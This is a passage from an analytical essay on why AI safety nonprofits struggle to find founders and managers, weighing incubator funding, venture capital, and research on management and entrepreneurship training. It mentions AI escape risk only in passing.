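The organizations that came out of the pilot were short of money too. Eight of the 11 sought a total of between $3.8 million and $4.8 million. Luthien sought $500,000 and soon raised about two-fifths of it. Wiser Human, which tests safeguards against AI systems that try to evade them, sought $400,000 and got $15,000. Coordinal's founders had sought a total of $500,000 for their two earlier projects and raised $110,000 for their joint one. Catalyze's donors had grants of this size in mind, since Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* suggests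 $50,000 to $300,000 to launch an organization. But a founder who has to pay a year's rent and hire two engineers needs an amount near the top of that range.

Yet in autumn 2025 Catalyze Impact wrote that funding existed and that the main shortage was of talented founders. It wrote this in a job advertisement for someone to find founders, and gave no figures on how many of the 200 applicants had been good enough. Its 2023 list of risks may explain what it meant. Catalyze rated the risk of attracting fewer than seven suitable researchers with a promising direction as medium, and the risk of attracting fewer than seven suitable entrepreneurs as low, so it expected people who could run things to be easier to find than people who knew what to work on.

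By 2026 money was arriving faster. Surplus, a new incubator for software startups from Manifund and the San Francisco workspace Mox, planned to take about ten founders for 12 weeks. Its organizer wrote in *Find funding fast* that he had raised $1.5 million in the month since launching it. He had interviewed 20 founders and was still looking for more. BlueDot pays $2,000 to anyone who refers a person it accepts. Seldon Lab's list of the most likely ways it could fail included key founders joining AI companies instead.

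On this evidence, money was the tighter limit for new nonprofits until at least early 2025, and good founders probably became the tighter limit for incubators in 2026. The comparison is rough because Surplus's organizer already ran a funding platform and knew many donors, whereas Catalyze was new and its founder had to introduce herself. The newer programmes would also have to advertise for founders even if founders weren't scarce.

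Kidd gave Haimes an explanation that lies between the two. He said that many projects deserve money and don't get it, but also that it is very hard to find something worth funding that Coefficient Giving hasn't funded. A researcher can publish a good paper and get a reference from a senior colleague, but a founder has no standard route to a donor. He said that even successful founders often start with only enough money for three to six months. If Kidd is right, the incubators' most valuable service is probably introducing founders to donors, which costs little. Luthien's founder credited Catalyze with structure, information and connections, and had over a year's funding within three months of the programme.

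### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Failed projects rarely publish their results. Kidd said that many people started field-building projects in 2022, when money was plentiful, and that MATS was one of the few to survive. A list of those projects, with when and why each closed, would tell us more about founding than the history of MATS does. It would show whether their founders ran out of money after FTX collapsed or never had a workable plan.

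Young companies normally get support from several programmes, so adding up the incubators' successes would also count some organizations more than once and exaggerate how many founders the incubators have produced. Luthien appears in the records of both Catalyze and Seldon, and a separate fund gave it a grant. Lucid Computing, which verifies where AI computation takes place, went through Seldon, and Kidd also credits Halcyon with helping to launch it. TamperSec had support from SFF and Impact Academy as well as its two incubators.

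It is hardest to know what the founders would have done without help. Coordinal's Mehta said he could not imagine the organization existing without Catalyze, and he may be right. But TamperSec's founder had been working on it full-time since September 2024, two months before the pilot began. Participants thought on average that the pilot had brought their work forward by about 11 months. If all 11 organizations would otherwise have started 11 months later, the pilot added about ten organization-years of work. This is well worth having, but a much smaller effect than creating 11 organizations.

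None of the figures above has a comparison group, though an incubator could easily create one. Suppose it accepts 20 of 200 applicants and also keeps in touch with the 20 it only just rejected. Two years later, 12 of the accepted applicants and 7 of the rejected ones are running an organization. The programme then accounts for about five organizations, since about seven of the 12 founders would have started one anyway. At Catalyze's original budget, each of those five would have cost $127,000, instead of the $53,000 we get by counting all 12. That would still be a good price if the organizations were good. With only 20 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the incubator would have to pool three or four rounds.

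### Whether a founder needs research experience

A commenter on Kidd's post argued that almost nobody should found an AI safety organization without first working in the field for some time, because founders must keep judging what is best without a mentor to defer to and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. The commenter expected most attempts to start interpretability groups to fail, and struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one "highly experienced and competent co-founder". Another reader asked whether Apollo had such a co-founder when it started.

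Apollo may well be a counterexample to the commenter's rule if experience means having led a research group for years, but it probably fits the rule if experience means having done good research on the problem, since Kidd names Hobbhahn among the founders who work mainly as researchers. Hobbhahn himself thinks people can learn to lead research on the job, so he would require less experience than the commenter, but still a fair amount.

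MATS fits the commenter's argument less well. In the long reply to Kidd, the commenter said MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, which made the programme harder for them to steer. Kidd got research judgement from a committee of outside experts, and it was good enough to persuade the main funder. Relying on outside judgement is easier for a training programme, which chooses mentors once or twice a year, than for a research team, which must decide every week whether to abandon an experiment. The commenter partly agreed, and thought training and recruitment were a bit less risky to start than research if the founders had strong connections and a sense of what would work.

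They were also happy for inexperienced people to join an experienced co-founder, which is close to what Catalyze planned when it set out to pair researchers with entrepreneurs. So the disagreement is only about teams in which nobody has much experience. Settling it would require data on failed organizations as well as successful ones. If nine in ten successful organizations had an experienced founder, but so did nine in ten failures, experience would make no difference.

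Another commenter worried less about who founds organizations than about which organizations they start. The commenter argued that founders should do something everyone else has neglected, but that circulating a pitch, applying to incubators and collecting feedback lead people to start the fifth company that tests AI models. Catalyze's cohort gives this some support, since two of the 11 started out with nearly the same plan to automate safety research. But it also included two groups with riskier plans, one that protects employees who take on the big AI companies and another that records the brain activity of mice in the hope of one day emulating a whole brain.

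### Investors as a way around donors

Founders who can't persuade a donor, or don't want to depend on one, can look for investors. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2023 that there are far more venture capitalists than donors. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* lists six AI security startups that launched with venture money in 2025, including Theorem, Lucid Computing and TamperSec.

The largest success so far is Goodfire, an interpretability company that raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). That round was nearly twice what philanthropic funders gave to the entire field in 2024, by McAleese's count.

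The gap between Goodfire's $150 million and Wiser Human's $15,000 does not show that nonprofits mainly lack donors, because the founders are not comparable. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had already built a recruiting company that raised $80 million, so investors had a record to judge. It would be better to compare nonprofits and startups from the same incubator. Catalyze accepted both, and could publish what each had raised after two years.

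Ralston argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety work needs investors because it cannot reach sufficient scale through philanthropy and regulation alone. He also argues that safety lets an industry grow, as it did in air travel and cybersecurity. He was president of Y Combinator until 2022 and now runs the Safe AI Fund, which has invested in Lucid Computing and in the AI Underwriting Company, a developer of insurance standards for AI agents.

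Ralston's examples suggest a limit to his argument. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, and a company that is hacked pays for much of the damage, so both have reason to buy safety. But the harm from an AI system that escapes human control would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from its developer. Insurance has a similar limit, because no insurer could pay the claims from a catastrophe on that scale. Ralston concedes that the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems and permanent authoritarian rule, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and need public investment.

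Critics think that investors also change what founders work on. A commenter on Kidd's post wrote that startup ideas that both attract venture capital and help with AI safety are very hard to find, and that looking for them is likely to produce projects that sound good and achieve nothing. Hobbhahn more mildly advised founders to check that their strategy was compatible with an investor's and to be honest about their goals, because a company must eventually sell a product.

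TamperSec, a member of Catalyze's cohort, can sell its box to companies that fear the theft of their models, and governments could use the same box to verify a treaty on AI. Investors would therefore be paying for something that the field wants anyway. More Light, from the same cohort, protects employees of AI companies. It asked for $700,000 for its first year and has no obvious customer. A field that relied on investors would get TamperSec's box but probably not More Light's protection for employees.

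Startups may not escape philanthropic funders for long. Manifund's *Surplus, an Incubator for Public Good* describes 2026 as an excellent time to start a for-profit company, because Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation have so much to give, and charities can both invest in companies and buy their services. A startup that relies on such customers still depends on donors' judgement of what is useful, but only after investors have paid for the first version.

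## Rare together or undeveloped: research vision and management ability

The founder of a research organization usually needs both research vision and some management ability. If few people could have both, a funder should search widely for the exceptions or stop requiring both. If many people could have both but never get the practice, the funder should pay for that practice. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about the people themselves, and most of the good evidence comes from other fields.

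### What people say is rare

Hobbhahn suspected in 2023 that people with both the entrepreneurial skill to build an organization and the technical talent to steer a good agenda "may just be fairly rare". He gave no evidence, and elsewhere in the same essay he leaned toward the view that these abilities can be developed. He thought that people could learn to lead research on the job, and that management was mostly a matter of whether an organization made developing its own managers a priority. He recommended ordinary management books as a reasonable start, but admitted that his own experience was very limited.

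In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd claims that cautious, theory-minded people seldom win over investors or rush a first product out. This claim about temperament doesn't cover management. A cautious theorist can be a patient and attentive manager, and plenty of bold founders manage badly. Even if Kidd is right, the field could have enough people able to run a team of ten and still lack people willing to start one.

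In the 2024 MATS interviews, several employers who wanted a manager with strong research vision told yams and colleagues that vision seemed anticorrelated with collaborative skills such as compromise. The interviewers themselves guessed that fluency in the field's culture may be somewhat anticorrelated with the people skills every growing organization needs. Insiders who lack people skills may simply need management experience, and outsiders who lack fluency may need time in the field. Experience is less likely to cure an unwillingness to compromise, because a researcher with strong vision may refuse to give way when she thinks, perhaps rightly, that her colleagues are wrong.

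None of these claims is based on a measurement. yams and colleagues also reported that abilities tend to converge with experience, so experienced researchers often don't fit any one of MATS's types, which counts against the claims. This convergence could occur because people pick up the missing ability by working, or because researchers who never pick it up leave the field before they become experienced.

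### How many people have both

Suppose we score everyone in some pool on research vision and on management ability, and call a person strong if they are in the top 5%. If the two scores are independent, 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 person in 400, is strong in both. If the scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the top 5% begins at z = 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and

P(strong in both) = 0.05² + ∫₀^ρ exp(−z² / (1 + r)) / (2π√(1 − r²)) dr

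The first term is the answer for independent scores. The integral raises it when ρ is positive and lowers it when ρ is negative. A correlation of +0.3 gives about 1 in 140, and −0.3 gives about 1 in 2,200, a sixteenfold difference. Both correlations are modest enough that an employer who knew thirty people well could easily miss them.

The table applies these rates to a pool of 2,203 people, the number who applied to MATS for summer 2026. Its last two columns relax the management standard from the top 5% to the top 20%.

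| Correlation | Strong in both | Expected among 2,203 people | Top 5% in vision, top 20% in management | Expected among 2,203 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1 in 140 | 16 | 1 in 49 | 45 |
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 5 or 6 | 1 in 100 | 22 |
| −0.3 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 | 1 in 310 | 7 |

The standard matters a great deal, and the top 5% was an arbitrary choice. A founder who will direct six people for the first two years probably doesn't need to be in the top 5% for management ability. If the top 20% is good enough, the number of suitable people rises about threefold if the two abilities are positively correlated and about sevenfold if they are negatively correlated.

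If a training programme raised everyone's management ability by a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest gain, the share of people who meet the original standard would rise from 5% to 7.4%. If the two abilities are independent, 1 person in 270 would then be strong in both, about 50% more people than before. Small average improvements have large effects on the number of people above a high bar. The combination can therefore be both rare and teachable, and a funder who believes it is rare still has a reason to pay for training.

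A founding team can also divide the two abilities. Whatever the correlation between them, about 110 of the 2,203 people are strong in vision and about 110 are strong managers, so they could form roughly a hundred pairs. Employers seem to think about larger teams this way too. Many of those who spoke to yams and colleagues wanted something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Only the Connectors in such a team would need research vision, and they would not need to manage anyone.

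Pairing only works if the partners get on, though. If Hobbhahn is right that the combination is merely uncommon, a good matchmaker can solve the problem, as Catalyze Impact hoped to do by introducing researchers to entrepreneurs. But if the MATS interviewees are right that people with vision dislike compromise, incubators' matches will often fail, because co-founders have to compromise a lot.

### Why staff can show a trade-off that applicants lack

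The interviewees' impression could be accurate about the people they met but wrong about people in general. Suppose research vision and management ability are unrelated among 10,000 applicants, and 500 are strong in vision and 500 in management, including 25 who are strong in both. If employers hire everyone who is strong in either, they hire 975 people.

Of the 500 hires with strong vision, 25 are also strong managers, or one in twenty. All 475 hires without strong vision are strong managers, because otherwise nobody would have hired them. Among staff, the correlation between being strong in one and being strong in the other is therefore −0.95, although among applicants it is zero. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Selecting staff this way can even reverse a real relationship. If the abilities had a correlation of +0.3 among applicants, 71 people would be strong in both, but a manager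 would still see a steep trade-off among staff.

Real employers don't follow such a crude rule, and any who prefer candidates with some of both abilities would see a weaker pattern. But the MATS interviewees were exposed to this problem. They were judging candidates for leadership posts, and people with neither ability rarely do anything impressive enough to be considered. So their testimony is poor evidence about what would happen if someone taught management to an ordinary group of promising researchers.

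Kidd's claim has a similar weakness. People who worry about AI and like building companies may join Anthropic or start a firm, so anyone looking for founders among nonprofit researchers would miss them. If we count the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as the field's founders, as Kidd's critic does, then some very prominent people have combined concern about AI with a desire to found organizations. Kidd himself names eight successful founders who work mainly as researchers, so some people can both lead research and start an organization. We can't tell from these examples how common such people are, and in some of those organizations a colleague may do most of the managing.

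A training programme could easily test whether research vision and management ability are correlated, because it sees applicants before selection. MATS, for example, could randomly sample 200 applicants, including ones it would reject. Researchers would score a short research plan from each applicant without knowing who wrote it. Other judges would rate how each applicant handles a stalled project and an unhappy colleague played by an actor. With 200 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.14, small enough to distinguish −0.3 from zero. The exercise would measure potential crudely, and junior applicants may not resemble the forty-year-olds whom organizations want as leaders. The results would still be better evidence than impressions of people who have already passed through several rounds of selection.

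### The best salespeople as managers

There is good evidence from business on a related question, whether people who excel at a job are good at managing others who do it. The Peter Principle is the idea that organizations promote people for being good at their present job even when others would manage better. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested it with records from 131 American firms covering 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers between 2005 and 2011. They measured each manager by how much workers sold under that manager compared with what the same workers sold under others.

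Firms strongly favoured good sellers for promotion. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month, and being the top seller in a team roughly tripled the chance. But among those who became managers, someone who had sold twice as much as another got about 6% less in sales from each subordinate. In a typical team of five, the loss adds up to almost a third of one worker's sales.

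That last comparison has the flaw described above, since it covers only people who were promoted. Firms may have promoted weak sellers only when they looked like exceptional managers, which would make selling and managing look opposed even if they were unrelated among all 38,843 workers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at workers who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting unusually many people that month. Among these workers, too, the strong sellers turned out to be worse managers than the weak ones, so firms were holding top sellers to a lower standard of managerial promise. They estimated that promoting whoever looked likely to manage best would have raised average managerial quality by 30%.

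This doesn't mean that selling ability makes people bad managers. The firms may have accepted some weaker managers because the hope of promotion makes everyone else sell harder. The more useful finding for AI safety is that workers who had shared credit for sales with more colleagues became better managers. Firms could see who shared credit before promoting anyone, yet they did not consistently take it into account. A research organization similarly knows who helps other people's projects along and whose co-authors work with them again, and it could give this more weight than a list of publications when choosing a team lead.

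How far the result applies to research depends on how much a research manager needs to know about research. Junior researchers often don't know which experiment to run, whereas salespeople mostly know what to sell, so an able researcher may do more good as a manager than an able salesperson does. *Next Generation Leaders Programme* (Kingsley-Smith, Short and colleagues, 2022), a study of biomedical researchers, refers to theories of "expert leadership", which hold that specialist knowledge and credibility make leaders more effective. Kidd's critic takes this view of the whole field, and thinks the Centre for Effective Altruism suffered from many years of leaders without research experience. Kidd was not persuaded, and neither offered evidence beyond particular cases.

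### Teaching management to firms

Benson and colleagues studied whom firms chose, which leaves open whether firms could have taught the people they had. The best-known experiment on that question took place in textile firms around Mumbai. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, 17 firms with 28 plants took part from 2008. Consultants spent about 15 days over one month at every plant, diagnosing its management and recommending changes. For another four months, they spent about 15 days a month helping only the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms put the advice into practice. They worked on 38 practices that are standard in richer countries, such as recording defects by type and rewarding staff for performance.

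In the first year, productivity in the plants that got this help rose by 16.6%. Defects fell by about half, output rose by 9.4%, and the researchers estimated that profit rose by around $325,000 per plant per year. The other plants had also received a diagnosis and a list of recommendations, so the gains measure what months of hands-on help add to written advice. This suggests that a reading list alone may not be enough to produce managers.

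Bloom, Eifert and colleagues concluded in *Does Management Matter?* that the owners had not already adopted these practices mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the less common practices, and others knew about the simple ones but apparently doubted that they were profitable. Hobbhahn's advice about management books assumes that founders already know what they lack, and some probably do. But a founder who thinks good researchers need no managing is in the same position as a mill owner who thinks counting defects is a waste of time.

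Nine years after the experiment, the economists returned and found that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though a large gap remained between them and the comparison plants (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). The most common reasons included managers leaving and directors having too little time. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. These problems would matter more in AI safety, where an organization of nine may have only one person who knows how to run a performance review, and AI companies may hire that person away. If good practice rarely passes between organizations, a field of many small ones has to teach it many times over.

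The Indian firms averaged about 270 employees and most of the 38 practices suit a factory, so the 16.6% can't carry over to a research group. The consulting time is a better guide. Each treated plant got about 75 days of consulting for about 160 employees, or roughly half a day per employee. At that rate, a nine-person organization would need about four days. It would probably need more, because an adviser has to learn how any organization works before helping it, but the cost would still be small compared with the founder's salary.

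*Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a review updated about once a year, reports that individual consulting improved smaller firms, with an average of 14 workers, as well as larger ones. It also notes that such help is expensive and hard to scale. Those are serious objections for a government that wants to reach a hundred thousand firms, but they are much weaker for AI safety, which has far fewer organizations.

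### Teaching people to start firms

Classroom courses are cheaper but have smaller effects. A typical one lasts 3 to 12 days and costs about $177 a person. McKenzie and colleagues combined the randomized trials of such courses in developing countries and found that training raised sales by an average of 4.7% and profits by 10.7%. Adding three new studies lowered these averages from 5.6% and 12.1% in the previous edition of their review. They think the averages may be an upper bound, because researchers tend to pick the best trainers and take care over the details.

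The effects are small because a course may teach 20 or 30 business practices, but the average participant improves only one or two. More intensive courses, and courses that select their participants more strictly, have done better. Most early trials found no significant effect on profits or sales, and McKenzie (2021), in *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries*, argued that people had wrongly concluded from this that training doesn't work. The trials were too small to detect a gain of 5–10%. By a common rule of thumb, if the standard deviation of firms' profits is about equal to their mean, a trial needs some 1,600 firms in each group to detect a 10% gain reliably. AI safety has nowhere near that many organizations, so a trial there could not reliably detect a 10% gain in what its organizations achieve. Trials there will have to measure more direct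 effects of the training, such as what managers do each week or whether their staff stay.

Most of the evidence also concerns people very unlike the founder of a research group. The most common firm in developing countries is one self-employed person with no paid workers. Training such people improved their own chances of employment but tended not to create jobs for others, and creating jobs for others is the purpose of training founders for AI safety.

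An experiment in Togo bears on Kidd's claim about temperament. Experimenters assigned 500 owners of very small businesses to a course on showing initiative, 500 to a leading conventional business course and 500 to no course. Over two years, the initiative course raised profits by 30%, while the conventional course raised them by 11%, which could have been chance. So a short course can teach at least some of what looks like an entrepreneurial temperament. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that owners of medium-sized firms lack drive, and the result may not hold for them. It may hold for researchers if Kidd is right that caution holds them back. An incubator could find out by offering the course to a random half of the applicants it rejects and comparing how many in each half start something within two years.

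Busso, Park and Irazoque (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Management Training Programs*, pooled 431 estimates from 44 studies, nearly all randomized trials, and found positive average effects on management practices, productivity, profits and survival. Courses for future entrepreneurs improved practices and survival most, while courses for working managers improved productivity and profits most. Training in soft skills, such as communication and decision-making, raised productivity. Longer programmes did slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra cost, which seems at odds with the finding that intensive courses work best. Intensive courses may work better because they provide more help each week.

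Only 17% of those estimates come from developed countries, where nearly all AI safety organizations are. Busso and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Hogendoorn and others, which found that entrepreneurship training in industrialized countries had no significant effect on profits, firm size or entrepreneurs' earnings. The evidence is therefore least encouraging in the economies most relevant to AI safety. One explanation is that people in rich countries already know the basic practices, as most founders of AI safety organizations surely do. In at least one case, though, the benefits of training lasted. Busso and colleagues describe a management programme, studied by Giorcelli, whose firms had higher survival, productivity and sales for 15 years.

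McKenzie and colleagues' review of developing countries offers little guidance on incubators, the nearest thing AI safety has to founder training. They find that accelerators appear to have positive effects, but that nobody knows how much comes from the programme and how much from picking promising firms. The AI safety incubators' results have the same gap. Two cheaper methods look more relevant. Matching owners with peers who run good businesses has had promising results, though they depend on the peer, and Kidd's proposed founder networks would be a version of this. Mentoring may also help advanced firms that want to innovate.

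### Teaching scientists to lead

All of those trainees ran businesses. Scientists are a closer comparison, but the controlled evidence on them is thin and mostly concerns mentoring. A team led by scholars at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote an eight-hour, case-based course for people who supervise clinical researchers and tested it in a randomized trial at 16 institutions. According to *Development and assessment of a Mentor Training Workshop Series and Certificate Program*, the course improved mentors' skills, and many institutions have since adopted it. In *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence training academy*, Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues (2019) also used a randomized comparison group to test a course that included a 90-minute online module.

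So researchers can get better at supervising people in about a day, at least by the measures these courses use. This could help organizations that say they lack supervisors, and groups like MATS or Constellation could adopt such a course almost immediately. It is less clear whether better mentors produce better researchers. An eight-hour course won't teach a research lead to turn down a weak candidate, reassign a struggling colleague or drop a project that four people have worked on for a year.

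Broader leadership programmes for scientists exist, but the evidence on them is weaker. Kingsley-Smith and colleagues tested 26 biomedical researchers before and after an eight-month programme. Any improvement could come from the programme, from eight more months in the job, or from learning which answers were expected. They also note that formal leadership training for biomedical researchers remains uncommon. In *Profiling leadership*, a small survey of biologists, 31 of the research group leaders, or about 94%, had received no formal training in how to lead their group.

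Those leaders still became heads of groups, presumably because they were good at research. Universities have therefore long followed something like the Peter Principle, and science has kept working. Either research leaders learn enough management on the job, or science works fairly well with mediocre managers, or it would work much better with good ones and nobody has measured how much. The Indian mills also made money before the consultants came, so the fact that science works doesn't rule out the last possibility.

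Scientists who lead groups seem aware of the problem. The research leaders in *Leadership, Cooperation and Conflicts in Physics* (2026) put research firmly first, but admitted that they and their colleagues often failed to notice damaging team dynamics, common kinds of conflict and the pitfalls of leading. They wanted training when people's roles change, such as when an apprentice becomes a colleague or a colleague becomes a leader, and they wanted it to involve other leaders and take little time. They expected voluntary courses to attract a select group. If volunteers are mainly people who already care about managing well, these courses will miss the leaders who need them most, and comparing graduates with everyone else will make the courses look more effective than they are.

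An AI safety funder could avoid that problem by offering coaching to all new team leads at the organizations it supports and choosing at random who goes first. A trial with 50 leads in each group could detect only a large improvement in staff's ratings, about 0.6 standard deviations, so a null result would not rule out a smaller one. But funders could run the same trial for several years and combine the results.

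No trial cited here tried to teach research vision, the ability to choose better problems, and the MATS interviewees thought there was no quick way to teach it. yams and colleagues concluded that people get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing a lot of it in conversation with professionals, who have little time and mostly work in places that outsiders can't easily enter. The interviewees mostly agreed that identifying people with research vision takes weeks of conversation with several experts. Only a few thought that intelligence or a coding test would be enough.

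A researcher with good judgement can probably learn to manage adequately within a year or so, with some hands-on help. A good manager would need many years to develop research vision and may never succeed. Organizations should therefore get more people with both abilities by teaching researchers to manage than by teaching managers to choose research problems, provided that the researchers want to learn.

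### Why AI safety may leave the ability undeveloped

Even if management is fairly teachable, people need somewhere to learn it, and three features of the field make that hard. The first is that many of its people are new. Technical staff roughly doubled between McAleese's two counts, so about half of the people in the second count had either joined the field within three years or worked somewhere the first count missed. Some of the new people had managed others elsewhere, but the rest have had little time to move from junior researcher to team lead, which is when the physicists thought training helps most.

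The field's organizations are also small, which can leave managers without an experienced manager to learn from. If the field's 600 technical staff all worked in one organization where each manager directed six people, it would need about 100 managers, and 99 of them would have a more senior manager to learn from. If the same people were split into 67 organizations of nine, as McAleese's average implies, each founder might direct six people, one of whom directed the other two. The field would then have 67 founders with nobody above them and 67 other managers, each leading a team of two and learning from a founder who may also be a beginner. The real field is less extreme, since company safety teams and the UK's AI Security Institute are much larger than nine people. Most of the field's apprentice managers probably work for those employers, which is a problem for nonprofits that want to hire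 them, because nonprofits find it hard to match what AI companies pay.

yams and colleagues noted that organizations with many junior staff often promote managers from within, once people have been there more than a year and have the people skills. This route is barely open to a group of seven. They also thought it might be unnecessary for AI safety to train Amplifiers itself, because general work experience does this well. But the field seems to make poor use of people who gained that experience elsewhere, if the accounts of experienced professionals who could not get hired are representative. It then neither trains its own managers nor takes in many who learned elsewhere.

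Status and pay also discourage people from going into management. In the sales firms that Benson, Li and Shue studied, promotion was a reward, so top performers became managers whether or not they suited the job. By Kidd's account, research in AI safety often brings better pay and higher status than management. His *AI safety undervalues founders* traces the difference in status to the field's origins among academics and individual technical workers, whose culture admires the lone genius who proves something more than the leader who builds a large group of researchers. If he is right, AI safety organizations may make the opposite mistake to the sales firms, giving their best researchers good reason to avoid management and leaving it to whoever feels obliged to do it.

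An organization can change some of this on its own by paying a research manager as much as the best researcher on the team, giving new managers a coach, and letting managers return to research after a year without losing rank. The option to return would let a researcher who suspects she would be bad at managing try it with little risk to her career. If several organizations did all this and able researchers still refused to manage, temperament would start to look like the better explanation. If they accepted and did the job badly even with help, that would be the first real evidence that research vision and management ability are rarely found together.
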